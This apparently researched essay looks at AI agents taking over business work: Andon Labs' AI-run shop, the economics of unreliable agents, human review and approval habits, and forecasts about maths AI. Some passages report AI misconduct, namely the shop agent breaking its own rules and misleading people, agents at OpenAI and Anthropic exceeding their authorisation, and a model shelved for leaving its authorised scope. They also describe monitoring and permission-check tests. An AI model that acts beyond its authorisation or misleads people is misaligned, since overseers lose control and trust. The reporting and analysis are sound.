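Publicity affects the sales too. The shop's website advertises its coverage in *The New York Times*, *USA Today* and NBC News. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes customers who had gone out of their way to visit after hearing about the experiment. Luna wrote in a post that curiosity about the AI brings some people in, but only once. An ordinary boutique doesn't get this much free advertising, so $130 a day is probably worse than it looks. On the other hand, people who come to see an exhibit may not buy anything. Luna was instructed to make a profit, but the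 people around it were running an experiment, and one of the employees told Axios, "We're not pushing sales."

Andon Labs tests AI models for the companies that build them, so it gains from the attention whether or not the shop makes money. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) remarks that some might call the shop a stunt. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for it beyond marketing and concedes that his own article helps. The company benefits from stories that people repeat, and people are more likely to repeat one about a thousand toilet-seat covers than one about a month of correct orders. Press reports therefore probably exaggerate how strange Luna's work is from day to day. The failures themselves are probably real, since *Time* saw the logs and several reporters tried the shop.

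Andon Labs could learn more from simple counts than from the bank balance, which depends much more on the weather and the neighbourhood. It could publish how often the shop opened on time, how often Luna broke its own rules or misled somebody, and how often staff had to step in. These counts are close to the consistency and safety measures that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents. The program that monitors Luna already produces an alert whenever it detects a broken rule. Monthly totals of those alerts, with the date of each model change, would show whether newer models make Luna a better manager.

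## Why work is handed over before it is done reliably

Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a shop to see where it would fail, but most organisations hand work to agents because they expect to save money. An agent can cut costs even if it makes more mistakes than the person it replaces.

### When the less reliable worker is the better buy

An illustration with made-up figures shows how. A person does a task for $40 and fails 2% of the time. An agent does it for $2 and fails 10% of the time. If each failure costs F dollars, the expected cost of a task is:

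person: 40 + 0.02F

agent: 2 + 0.10F

The agent saves $38 on the work itself but adds 0.08F in expected failure costs, where F is the cost of one failure, so it is cheaper overall when F is below $475 (38/0.08). A business sorting holiday photographs, where a failure costs less than that, should use the agent even though it fails five times as often as the person. A business making payments, where a mistake costs $5,000, should keep the person, because the expected cost is $140 with her and $502 with the agent. An owner is therefore right to give an unreliable agent work if they hand over only the tasks where a failure costs less than $475.

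Now suppose the owner relies on a test that understates the agent's failure rate, putting it at 3%. The agent then seems to add only 0.01F in failures, and the limit rises from $475 to $3,800. On a task where a failure costs $2,000, the owner expects to pay $62 instead of $80, but the true expected cost is $202. The agent still saves money on tasks where a failure costs less than $475, so the first results may look fine. The owner loses money on tasks where a failure costs between $475 and $3,800, which an accurate test would have led the owner to keep with a person.

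In general:

limit = (person's price − agent's price) / (agent's failure rate − person's failure rate)

A small measurement error matters more the closer the agent's measured failure rate is to the person's. If the agent's measured rate had been 2.1%, the limit would have been $38,000. Errors of this size are realistic, since METR found that maintainers would reject much of the AI-written code that passes automated tests.

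Even with an accurate test, a firm may hand over work too early for everyone else if others pay for some of the failures. A firm that bears only a quarter of the cost, and leaves the rest to its customers, will find it worthwhile to use the agent on tasks where a failure costs up to $1,900 in total.

In *New Paper*, a post about their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that firms set a reliability threshold that an agent must pass before it is used outside testing. They think an agent doing high-stakes work without supervision would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They would set a lower threshold for a tool whose output a person reviews. In the example, too, the right threshold depends on how bad a failure would be and how often the person fails.

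### How much organisations have handed over

AI use is spreading steadily through American business. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of firms were using AI in early May 2026, as were 37% of firms with at least 250 employees. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of the same survey, shows the overall share rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, gives an average of 40.7% for the largest firms over the six most recent surveys. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because the Bureau used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function.

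These figures give little evidence of how much work firms hand over to AI, since a firm that uses a chatbot to polish its advertisements counts as a user. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed more detailed answers from about 117,000 businesses. Two-thirds of the firms that used AI did so only to help people with their tasks. Among firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. Job cuts because of AI were rare, at 2% of firms. Only about one business in ten answered the survey, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

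*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey report from the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said their company was scaling agents somewhere in the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% among smaller companies. The numbers are much lower within any one department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists 12% for IT, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing.

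However, the share of McKinsey's respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit was 37%, about the same as the year before. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. These figures are respondents' impressions, not audited accounts. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has little reason to understate the benefits.

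Many small businesses use AI without a formal policy on how employees may use it. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of its training programme for owners, 86% used AI, and 74% of those had no such policy, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), so most of the missing policies would cover chatbots.

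AI companies have handed over much more of their own work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the figure. OpenAI's agents complete research tasks that would take a person several hours, but people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had still needed human intervention. Handing over tasks that agents often fail can make sense in research, because a researcher can throw away a failed experiment.

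### Orders from management

Firms have handed over the most work in software, which also has the best records of what happened next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (code changes that go into the product) per engineer per month. The study uses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

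| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, according to its own labels, about 90% of pull requests came from AI. The order had little immediate effect. Each developer's output rose when they began using the tools and kept rising as they used them more. AI accounted for only part of the doubling, since output was also growing for other reasons. The main estimate in He et al. is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Two stricter methods give smaller effects, one of them not statistically significant.

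The pieces of work got larger, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work up. Developers worked slightly more days, but that explains at most a fifth of the gain. The increase therefore seems real, though nobody measured how much the extra code was worth.

Review changed the most. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so their number grew roughly ninefold. Many of the remaining reviews were approvals without comments. The target counted merged code regardless of how carefully anyone had read it, so none of this affected it.

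It isn't clear that the company made a mistake by dropping human reviews. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. If the reviews had been catching many serious errors, dropping them should have caused some visible trouble. But this company bought its engineers unlimited AI tools and encouraged them to experiment, so other firms may not do as well.

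Other companies have put more pressure on employees to use AI. According to He and colleagues, Shopify told all its staff that it expected them to use AI well, and Coinbase fired engineers for not taking up AI tools. An employee who could lose her job for using AI too little has a reason not to report that it is unreliable.

Competition probably adds to the pressure, though the evidence is indirect. In the cost example, a firm that switches to the agent can cut its price at once, and a rival that waits for better evidence will lose customers before the first firm's mistakes show up. That would help explain why 60% of McKinsey's respondents expect to spend more on AI next year although so few see a profit from it. They may also expect the profits to come later, and 80% said AI already makes them personally more productive. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, describe the same mismatch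 in many organisations, whose leaders urge their teams to adopt agents but find it hard to get any benefit.

### Human checking as the bottleneck

When coding gets faster, the remaining human steps look slow. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not rise.

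Demirer and colleagues blame the human steps between writing code and releasing it, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows what that implies. Let C be the amount of code and H the amount that people can review and release, both equal to 1 before AI. Then:

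output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising C by 180%, to 2.8, raises output to only 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it to no more than 1.26. With C at 2.8, doubling H would raise output to 2.27. A manager who sees only the output will therefore gain far more by getting code through review faster than by buying a better coding agent.

Hiring more reviewers or giving them better tools would raise H. Reviewing less carefully has the same effect on the number of releases, with no drawbacks at first. The company in He and colleagues' study added reviewers and automatic checks, but people commented on a smaller share of the changes.

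The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use. App usage may also be flat because customers take time to find new apps, rather than because the apps are poor.

The evidence on human review in open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. That gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before the agents arrived, to below 30%. Since their rate was already low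 in early 2024, AI can't explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for code written by people alone.

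### Approval that becomes a habit

A firm can have a person approve every decision and still lose most of the benefit of her judgement. By default, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they do refuse when a request seems worth reading.

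Anthropic tested how carefully people check an AI's permission requests. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, so people protecting their own code would probably refuse more often. But having less to lose doesn't explain as easily why refusals fell as sessions went on.

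In the cost example, the value of review depends on how many failures the reviewer catches. Suppose a person reviews each of the agent's tasks for $10, and correcting the failures she catches costs nothing extra. If she catches 80% of them, the failure rate drops from 10% to 2%, the same as when a person does the task. The total is $12 plus 0.02F, which is $28 cheaper per task than using a person, however expensive a failure is. If she catches only 13.6%, the failure rate is still 8.6%, and the agent is worth using only where a failure costs less than about $422, a lower limit than with no review.

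People also grant agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users still supervised the work, and interrupted Claude in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong may be better supervision than approving each action, provided that mistakes are visible and reversible.

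In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most individual approvals with an automatic check on several of its subscription plans. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, while the testers stopped 13.6%. Anthropic sells the product and designed the test, but that would not easily explain so large a difference. At these rates, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than under individual approval.

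The new default gives AI a great deal of authority at once, but people had already given up much of it when they stopped reading the permission requests. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off entirely. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Mistakes that appear too late

Even an honest trial can understate an agent's failure rate if it ends too soon. Suppose the agent in the cost example fails 10% of the time, but only 30% of its failures are discovered within a month. A one-month trial would then find a failure rate of 3%, the figure that led the owner to accept tasks whose failures cost up to $3,800. The person's 2% is based on years of work, long enough for most of her mistakes to be discovered.

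Software has the same problem. He and colleagues looked for bug fixes within 7 and 14 days of each AI-written change, and acknowledge that these measures miss many defects and give little indication of how easy the code will be to maintain. The share of AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026, so it was too early for anyone to know whether that code would be hard to understand in three years.

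In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant it had introduced a month earlier was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 people. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as with human staff and got answers in under two minutes instead of 11. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, which may well have been good enough for most chats.

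Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision much faster. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. It said the system had reduced the number of calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised and cancelled the cuts, admitting that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs. It had misjudged how much work was left for people, which a test of the AI system alone would not have measured.

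Gusto, a payroll company, restricted its agents without taking work away from them. According to Anthropic, Gusto's engineers were so tired of permission requests that they were starting to bypass the checks. Gusto adopted an automatic check instead, which has blocked an action in about one session in ten since mid-May.

Adobe seems to have handed some work to agents successfully. One of its teams keeps prices and promotions up to date on web pages for more than 90 countries, in over 30 languages. Agents now build and verify the pages, and engineers review the finished changes. This account comes from Anthropic, which supplies the tool and gives no error rates. Still, the work suits an agent because someone has already set the price, a program can check it against the page, and a mistake is easy to correct if a person notices it before customers do.

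Nobody has a good count of how many handovers end like Adobe's and how many like the bank's. Schneier and Sanders cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel 40% of their agent projects within two years, but that is a forecast. Gartner's main reason is that the projects aim at work where agents can't make much difference, not that agents are unreliable.

### Where people hold back

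Many organisations give agents less authority than they could. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions and couldn't see everything that happened in the customers' own systems. The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 actions, but customers seem to use agents mainly where mistakes can be undone.

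Anthropic concludes that models could handle more independence than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, whereas only 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. At an 80% success rate, METR's estimate was 27 minutes, so users who want dependable results may be giving the model about the right amount of independence.

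Data from Anthropic's own engineers better support its conclusion. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A cautious firm would want this pattern, with the model gaining freedom as it builds a record of success. These users know the model unusually well, though, and can often tell when its code is wrong.

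Developers sometimes withhold a whole model despite competitive pressure to release it. During 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their agents had exceeded their authorisation. In September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision delayed a valuable product but didn't hold back the product line for long, as OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

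The law can also require a person to take part. California's ban on dismissal decisions made by AI alone stops employers from handing over that authority to save time. How much such a rule protects workers depends on the person who approves the decision. People at Andon Labs reviewed the dismissal that their agent recommended, but one of them had already steered the agent towards it. If a manager approves 97 out of 100 recommendations, her signatures don't show whether she read them carefully.

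## Forecasts of which comes first, and how they stand

Several people predicted which would come first before AI had solved any famous open problem. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which uses mathematics to study AI safety, gave the fullest forecast in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025). He thought it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s and early 2030s, AI would be "vastly superhuman" in formal domains but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs.

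### Hilton's forecast

Hilton counts an AI as "vastly superhuman" at mathematics if, within a couple of hours, it can use a formal proof to settle any problem that a mathematician could settle informally in about ten years. He considered this a serious possibility within four to eight years (2029 to 2033). But he doubted that AI would automate more than a few percent of the economy by 2033, and expected world economic growth to stay below 10% a year.

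The forecast leaves out catastrophes, coordinated slowdowns and AI speeding up AI research. Hilton took these possibilities seriously, but wanted to show that mathematics could get far ahead without them.

Hilton's case for mathematics starts with games. Researchers needed relatively little effort to build superhuman AI for games that a program could easily score. Mathematics has the same advantage, and AI had gone from struggling with grade-school problems to olympiad gold in four years. To go beyond human ability, a model also needs practice problems that people haven't already solved. Hilton thought two further ingredients would be enough, given sufficient scale. The first is a way to automatically generate problems that cover most of the mathematics people care about and get harder gradually enough for the model to keep learning. The second is reliable translation from ordinary mathematical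 language into formal language. Translation is needed because purely informal marking would be too easy to exploit, while purely formal problems would miss what mathematicians find interesting. Hilton thought this work suited AI because people find it laborious.

He saw no such route for most other work. He expected some skill to carry over from checkable tasks, and companies to pay for slow, expensive feedback from the real world wherever this carryover wasn't enough. He estimated a lag of "2–5+" years because building the means to collect such feedback could take several years. He also extrapolated the revenue of AI companies, then about 0.01% of world output. OpenAI was projecting a tenfold rise over four years, and two such rises would bring AI companies' revenue to about 1% of world output by 2033.

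AlphaProof had already used a version of the mechanism described in the argument about mathematics. The predicted length of the lag has much weaker support, because it depends on a guess about how quickly companies can collect feedback that hardly any of them had tried to collect.

### What the replies disputed

Most of Hilton's critics accepted that mathematics would come first but questioned how long its lead would last. One commenter guessed that the olympiad gold medals of 2025 came from AI that had learned to check ordinary written proofs, without any formal language. If that ability kept improving, it might spread to other work that is fairly easy to check, such as much of software engineering, and mathematics would lose some of its lead. The reply was that such training probably still relied on known answers, which run out once problems are too hard for people. OpenAI's October manuscripts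 support each side a little. More than half of the main results came without Lean code, but somebody found a sign error within a day.

Another commenter thought the forecast depended heavily on leaving out AI research. AI that was superhuman at everything easy to check would already speed up that research, and fully automating research engineering might make AI progress three times as fast. A lag of two to five years would then shrink to between 8 and 20 months. This estimate is too optimistic where the delay comes from collecting feedback, because a year of shop results takes a year to collect however fast the research goes. The commenter still agreed with Hilton's order, and would have agreed more strongly if Hilton had said only that AI couldn't yet fully automate AI research.

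A third reply argued that finding proofs may not be what limits progress in mathematics. Some mathematicians say the harder part is deciding what to prove, which is also much harder to check than a proof.

The economic effects could also be larger than Hilton expected. He thought formal results were not the main bottleneck in most experimental sciences, but one commenter replied that making proofs easy to produce might create new ways of working. For example, an engineer who now spends six months and $50,000 on each prototype might be able to test dozens of designs a day mathematically. The commenter couldn't name an industry where this would work, but another commenter pointed to protein design, where AI that predicts protein structures has made something similar possible.

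### A scenario and two bets

Hilton's discussion thread also quotes *A history of the future*, a scenario L Rudolf L published in February 2025. In it, Google DeepMind solves one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems in 2025 or 2026, almost entirely with AI, using huge amounts of computing power to search through possible proofs. The news has little immediate effect except to deepen the existential crises of doctoral students in mathematics. Rudolf got the date right, but OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to announce such proofs. He was probably also wrong about the method for the Riemann Hypothesis. He expected tricks specific to one area of mathematics, but Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is too early to judge Rudolf's forecast that scientists would hand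 AI the theoretical part of almost any project by 2027.

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that match the best few of 2025, at a similar cost to human experts. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, which is a good bet only for someone who thinks AI has less than a 25% chance of doing this.

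*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms for a prediction market on the bet. The papers must be in number theory and good enough for *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal. The AI gets up to $100,000 of computing per paper and no detailed mathematical guidance, and Litt is the judge. The AI must be able to produce such papers repeatedly, although Litt wrote that an autonomous proof of something like the Riemann Hypothesis should also count.

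Litt changed his mind within a year. In July 2025 he wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison 2025). By February 2026 he expected to lose his bet with Besiroglu, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He has already lost a simpler bet. In December 2024 he bet Matt Schwartz at even odds that nobody would prove the Riemann Hypothesis by the end of 2026. He lost about six weeks before the deadline, and Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Schwartz won $200.

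Alpöge's proof doesn't settle the bet with Besiroglu, because Alpöge guided the work. OpenAI's October manuscripts come closer to meeting its terms, since nearly all of them reportedly came from a single prompt, but Litt would have to decide whether the number theory manuscripts are good enough.

### How much of the definition AI now meets

Forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) collects forecasts of when an AI working independently will solve one of the Clay problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the median answer was December 2035, though only 17 people had forecast. For the Riemann Hypothesis, according to Zvi, forecasters on the same site still expected 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement, and Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days earlier. The Forecasting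 Research Institute surveyed superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and they gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Clay problem by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

About a year after his forecast, Hilton wrote in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that "if anything, I was underestimating the pace of progress". The table compares his definition with OpenAI's October manuscripts and the Riemann proof.

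| Part of Hilton's definition | OpenAI's October manuscripts | Riemann Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A person only states the problem | Nearly always, according to OpenAI | No, Alpöge chose the directions |
| The answer takes a couple of hours | About three hours of computing on average | Six weeks |
| The proof is formal | About 42% of main results | Yes |
| The problem could take a mathematician ten years | Probably true of some | Yes, it was open for 167 years |
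| The AI can solve any problem of that difficulty | Published results for roughly 9% of problems posed | One proof can't show this |

The last row matters most. If people could have solved many of the other 91% of OpenAI's problems with ten years of work, its model falls well short of Hilton's definition. If nearly all of them were harder than that, the model may be close. OpenAI also left out results it considered minor, so the 9% understates what the model can do. A company could help settle this by publishing the problems its model fails on so that mathematicians could try to solve them without AI, though this could take years.

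It is also unclear how much computing the Riemann proof took. Mint's figure of more than 250,000 pages of output suggested very heavy use of Claude, but International Business Times reports that Alpöge has apologised for a joke about that number, so it is poor evidence. The six weeks include failed approaches and a person's working hours, so they don't show how long Claude would need if given the right approach at the start.

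An's *Forward looking* set a lower standard in early 2026. It predicted that by the end of the year, AI would be better than the median professional mathematician at both writing and checking research-level proofs in ordinary language. An listed results that would count against the prediction, including one-off successes that nobody could repeat. The prediction about writing proofs looks right, or nearly so, though nobody has run the direct comparison An asked for on hard, unseen problems. There is less evidence about checking. Good AI checkers should have caught the sign error before OpenAI published it, but one missed error doesn't show that the median mathematician would have done better.

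Some experts thought AI was much further behind. In August, Schneier (2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*. This was out of date within three months for proving theorems that somebody else has stated, but it may still hold for the rest of a mathematician's work. Litt argues in *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), published on 1 September, that models still struggle to build theories and find the right questions. The Riemann proof doesn't refute him, since the question was 167 years old and a mathematician chose the approach.

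### Whether the lag has appeared

The gap Hilton predicted is visible. In July 2026 the best agent completed about 16% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and Andon Labs' shop was still losing money in September. The office tasks in GDPval show a smaller gap, but their instructions include context that an employee would have to find out. Only 2% of firms in the large survey that Bonney and colleagues analysed had cut jobs because of AI, but this is weaker evidence because firms can take years to reorganise around a tool that already works.

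Nobody can know yet how long the gap will last. If vastly superhuman mathematics began in October 2026, which is a generous reading, a lag of two to five years would end between late 2028 and late 2031. October 2026 is also about three years before the earliest date Hilton forecast for mathematics, so his estimate for other work could be equally far off. The forecast's main assumption no longer holds, because AI companies have already handed some of their research to AI. A short lag could mean that Hilton was wrong about open-ended work, or that AI had sped up its own development, a possibility he had set aside.

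Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have a reason to expect a shorter lag. They argue that people have "meta-skills" that let them carry out projects of any length, and that the time horizon of an AI with these skills would grow faster and faster. In a discussion on Hilton's page, one of them said that the group's original forecast gave this kind of growth the same weight as steady doubling. Hilton thought METR's measurements justified a weight of no more than about 5%. The forecaster mostly agreed about the data, but said the group's case was mainly conceptual.

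The disagreement makes a moderate difference to forecasts for year-long projects. METR's highest estimate of a 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings away. Those doublings would take 28 months at four months each, or 21 months if each took 10% less time than the one before. In the second case, the horizon would grow without limit within 40 months. These dates apply to the mostly software-related tasks that METR measures, at a 50% success rate, so they don't show when an agent could run a shop dependably.

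Reactions to the Riemann proof differ on how far the skill behind it will carry over to other work. *Understanding AI* suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. According to Zvi, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime campaigner on the dangers of AI, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI. The two views are compatible if AI research is easier to test than wedding planning. OpenAI's figures suggest that only some AI research is easier to test, since its agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of research work.

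### The case for the opposite order

Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* is a forecasting market whose creator used to believe that only artificial general intelligence (AGI) could match a team of Fields medallists on any problem they could solve. AGI is roughly an AI as capable as people at nearly everything, so on that view AI would be able to do most office work by the time it reached this level in mathematics. In October 2025 traders put the chance of AI reaching this level before 2030 at 19%. The market becomes void if AGI arrives first, so 19% is the chance assuming AGI hasn't arrived, not the chance that mathematics comes first.

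Litt made a good argument for this view in the passage Willison quotes. He listed obstacles to AI doing high-quality mathematical research, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, and noted that many of them also keep AI from doing other jobs. These obstacles are smaller in most jobs than in proving a deep theorem, so an AI that overcame them in mathematics should already have overcome them elsewhere. Being able to check the finished proof might not help much. A model that works for a year on one theorem and then learns only whether the proof is valid gets about as little feedback as a manager who sees only the year's profit.

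The weak point in this argument is that a proof can be divided into lemmas, and Lean can check each one as soon as it is finished. Claude could therefore find out whether part of Alpöge's proof was valid before the whole proof was done. A manager can't check a year's decisions this way, because a good week's takings don't show that the week's decisions were right. But Lean's checks don't show which lemmas lead towards the theorem, and Alpöge supplied much of that direction in the Riemann proof. The argument may therefore still apply to AI that plans a long research programme alone.

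AI was useful in ordinary office work well before it could do original mathematics. Mathematics came first only by the higher standard of matching the best people. By Klarna's account, its AI assistant was already handling most of its customer service chats in February 2024, and the company kept it even after admitting that quality had suffered. Understanding AI dates the first somewhat famous open problem solved by a language model to May 2026, more than two years later.
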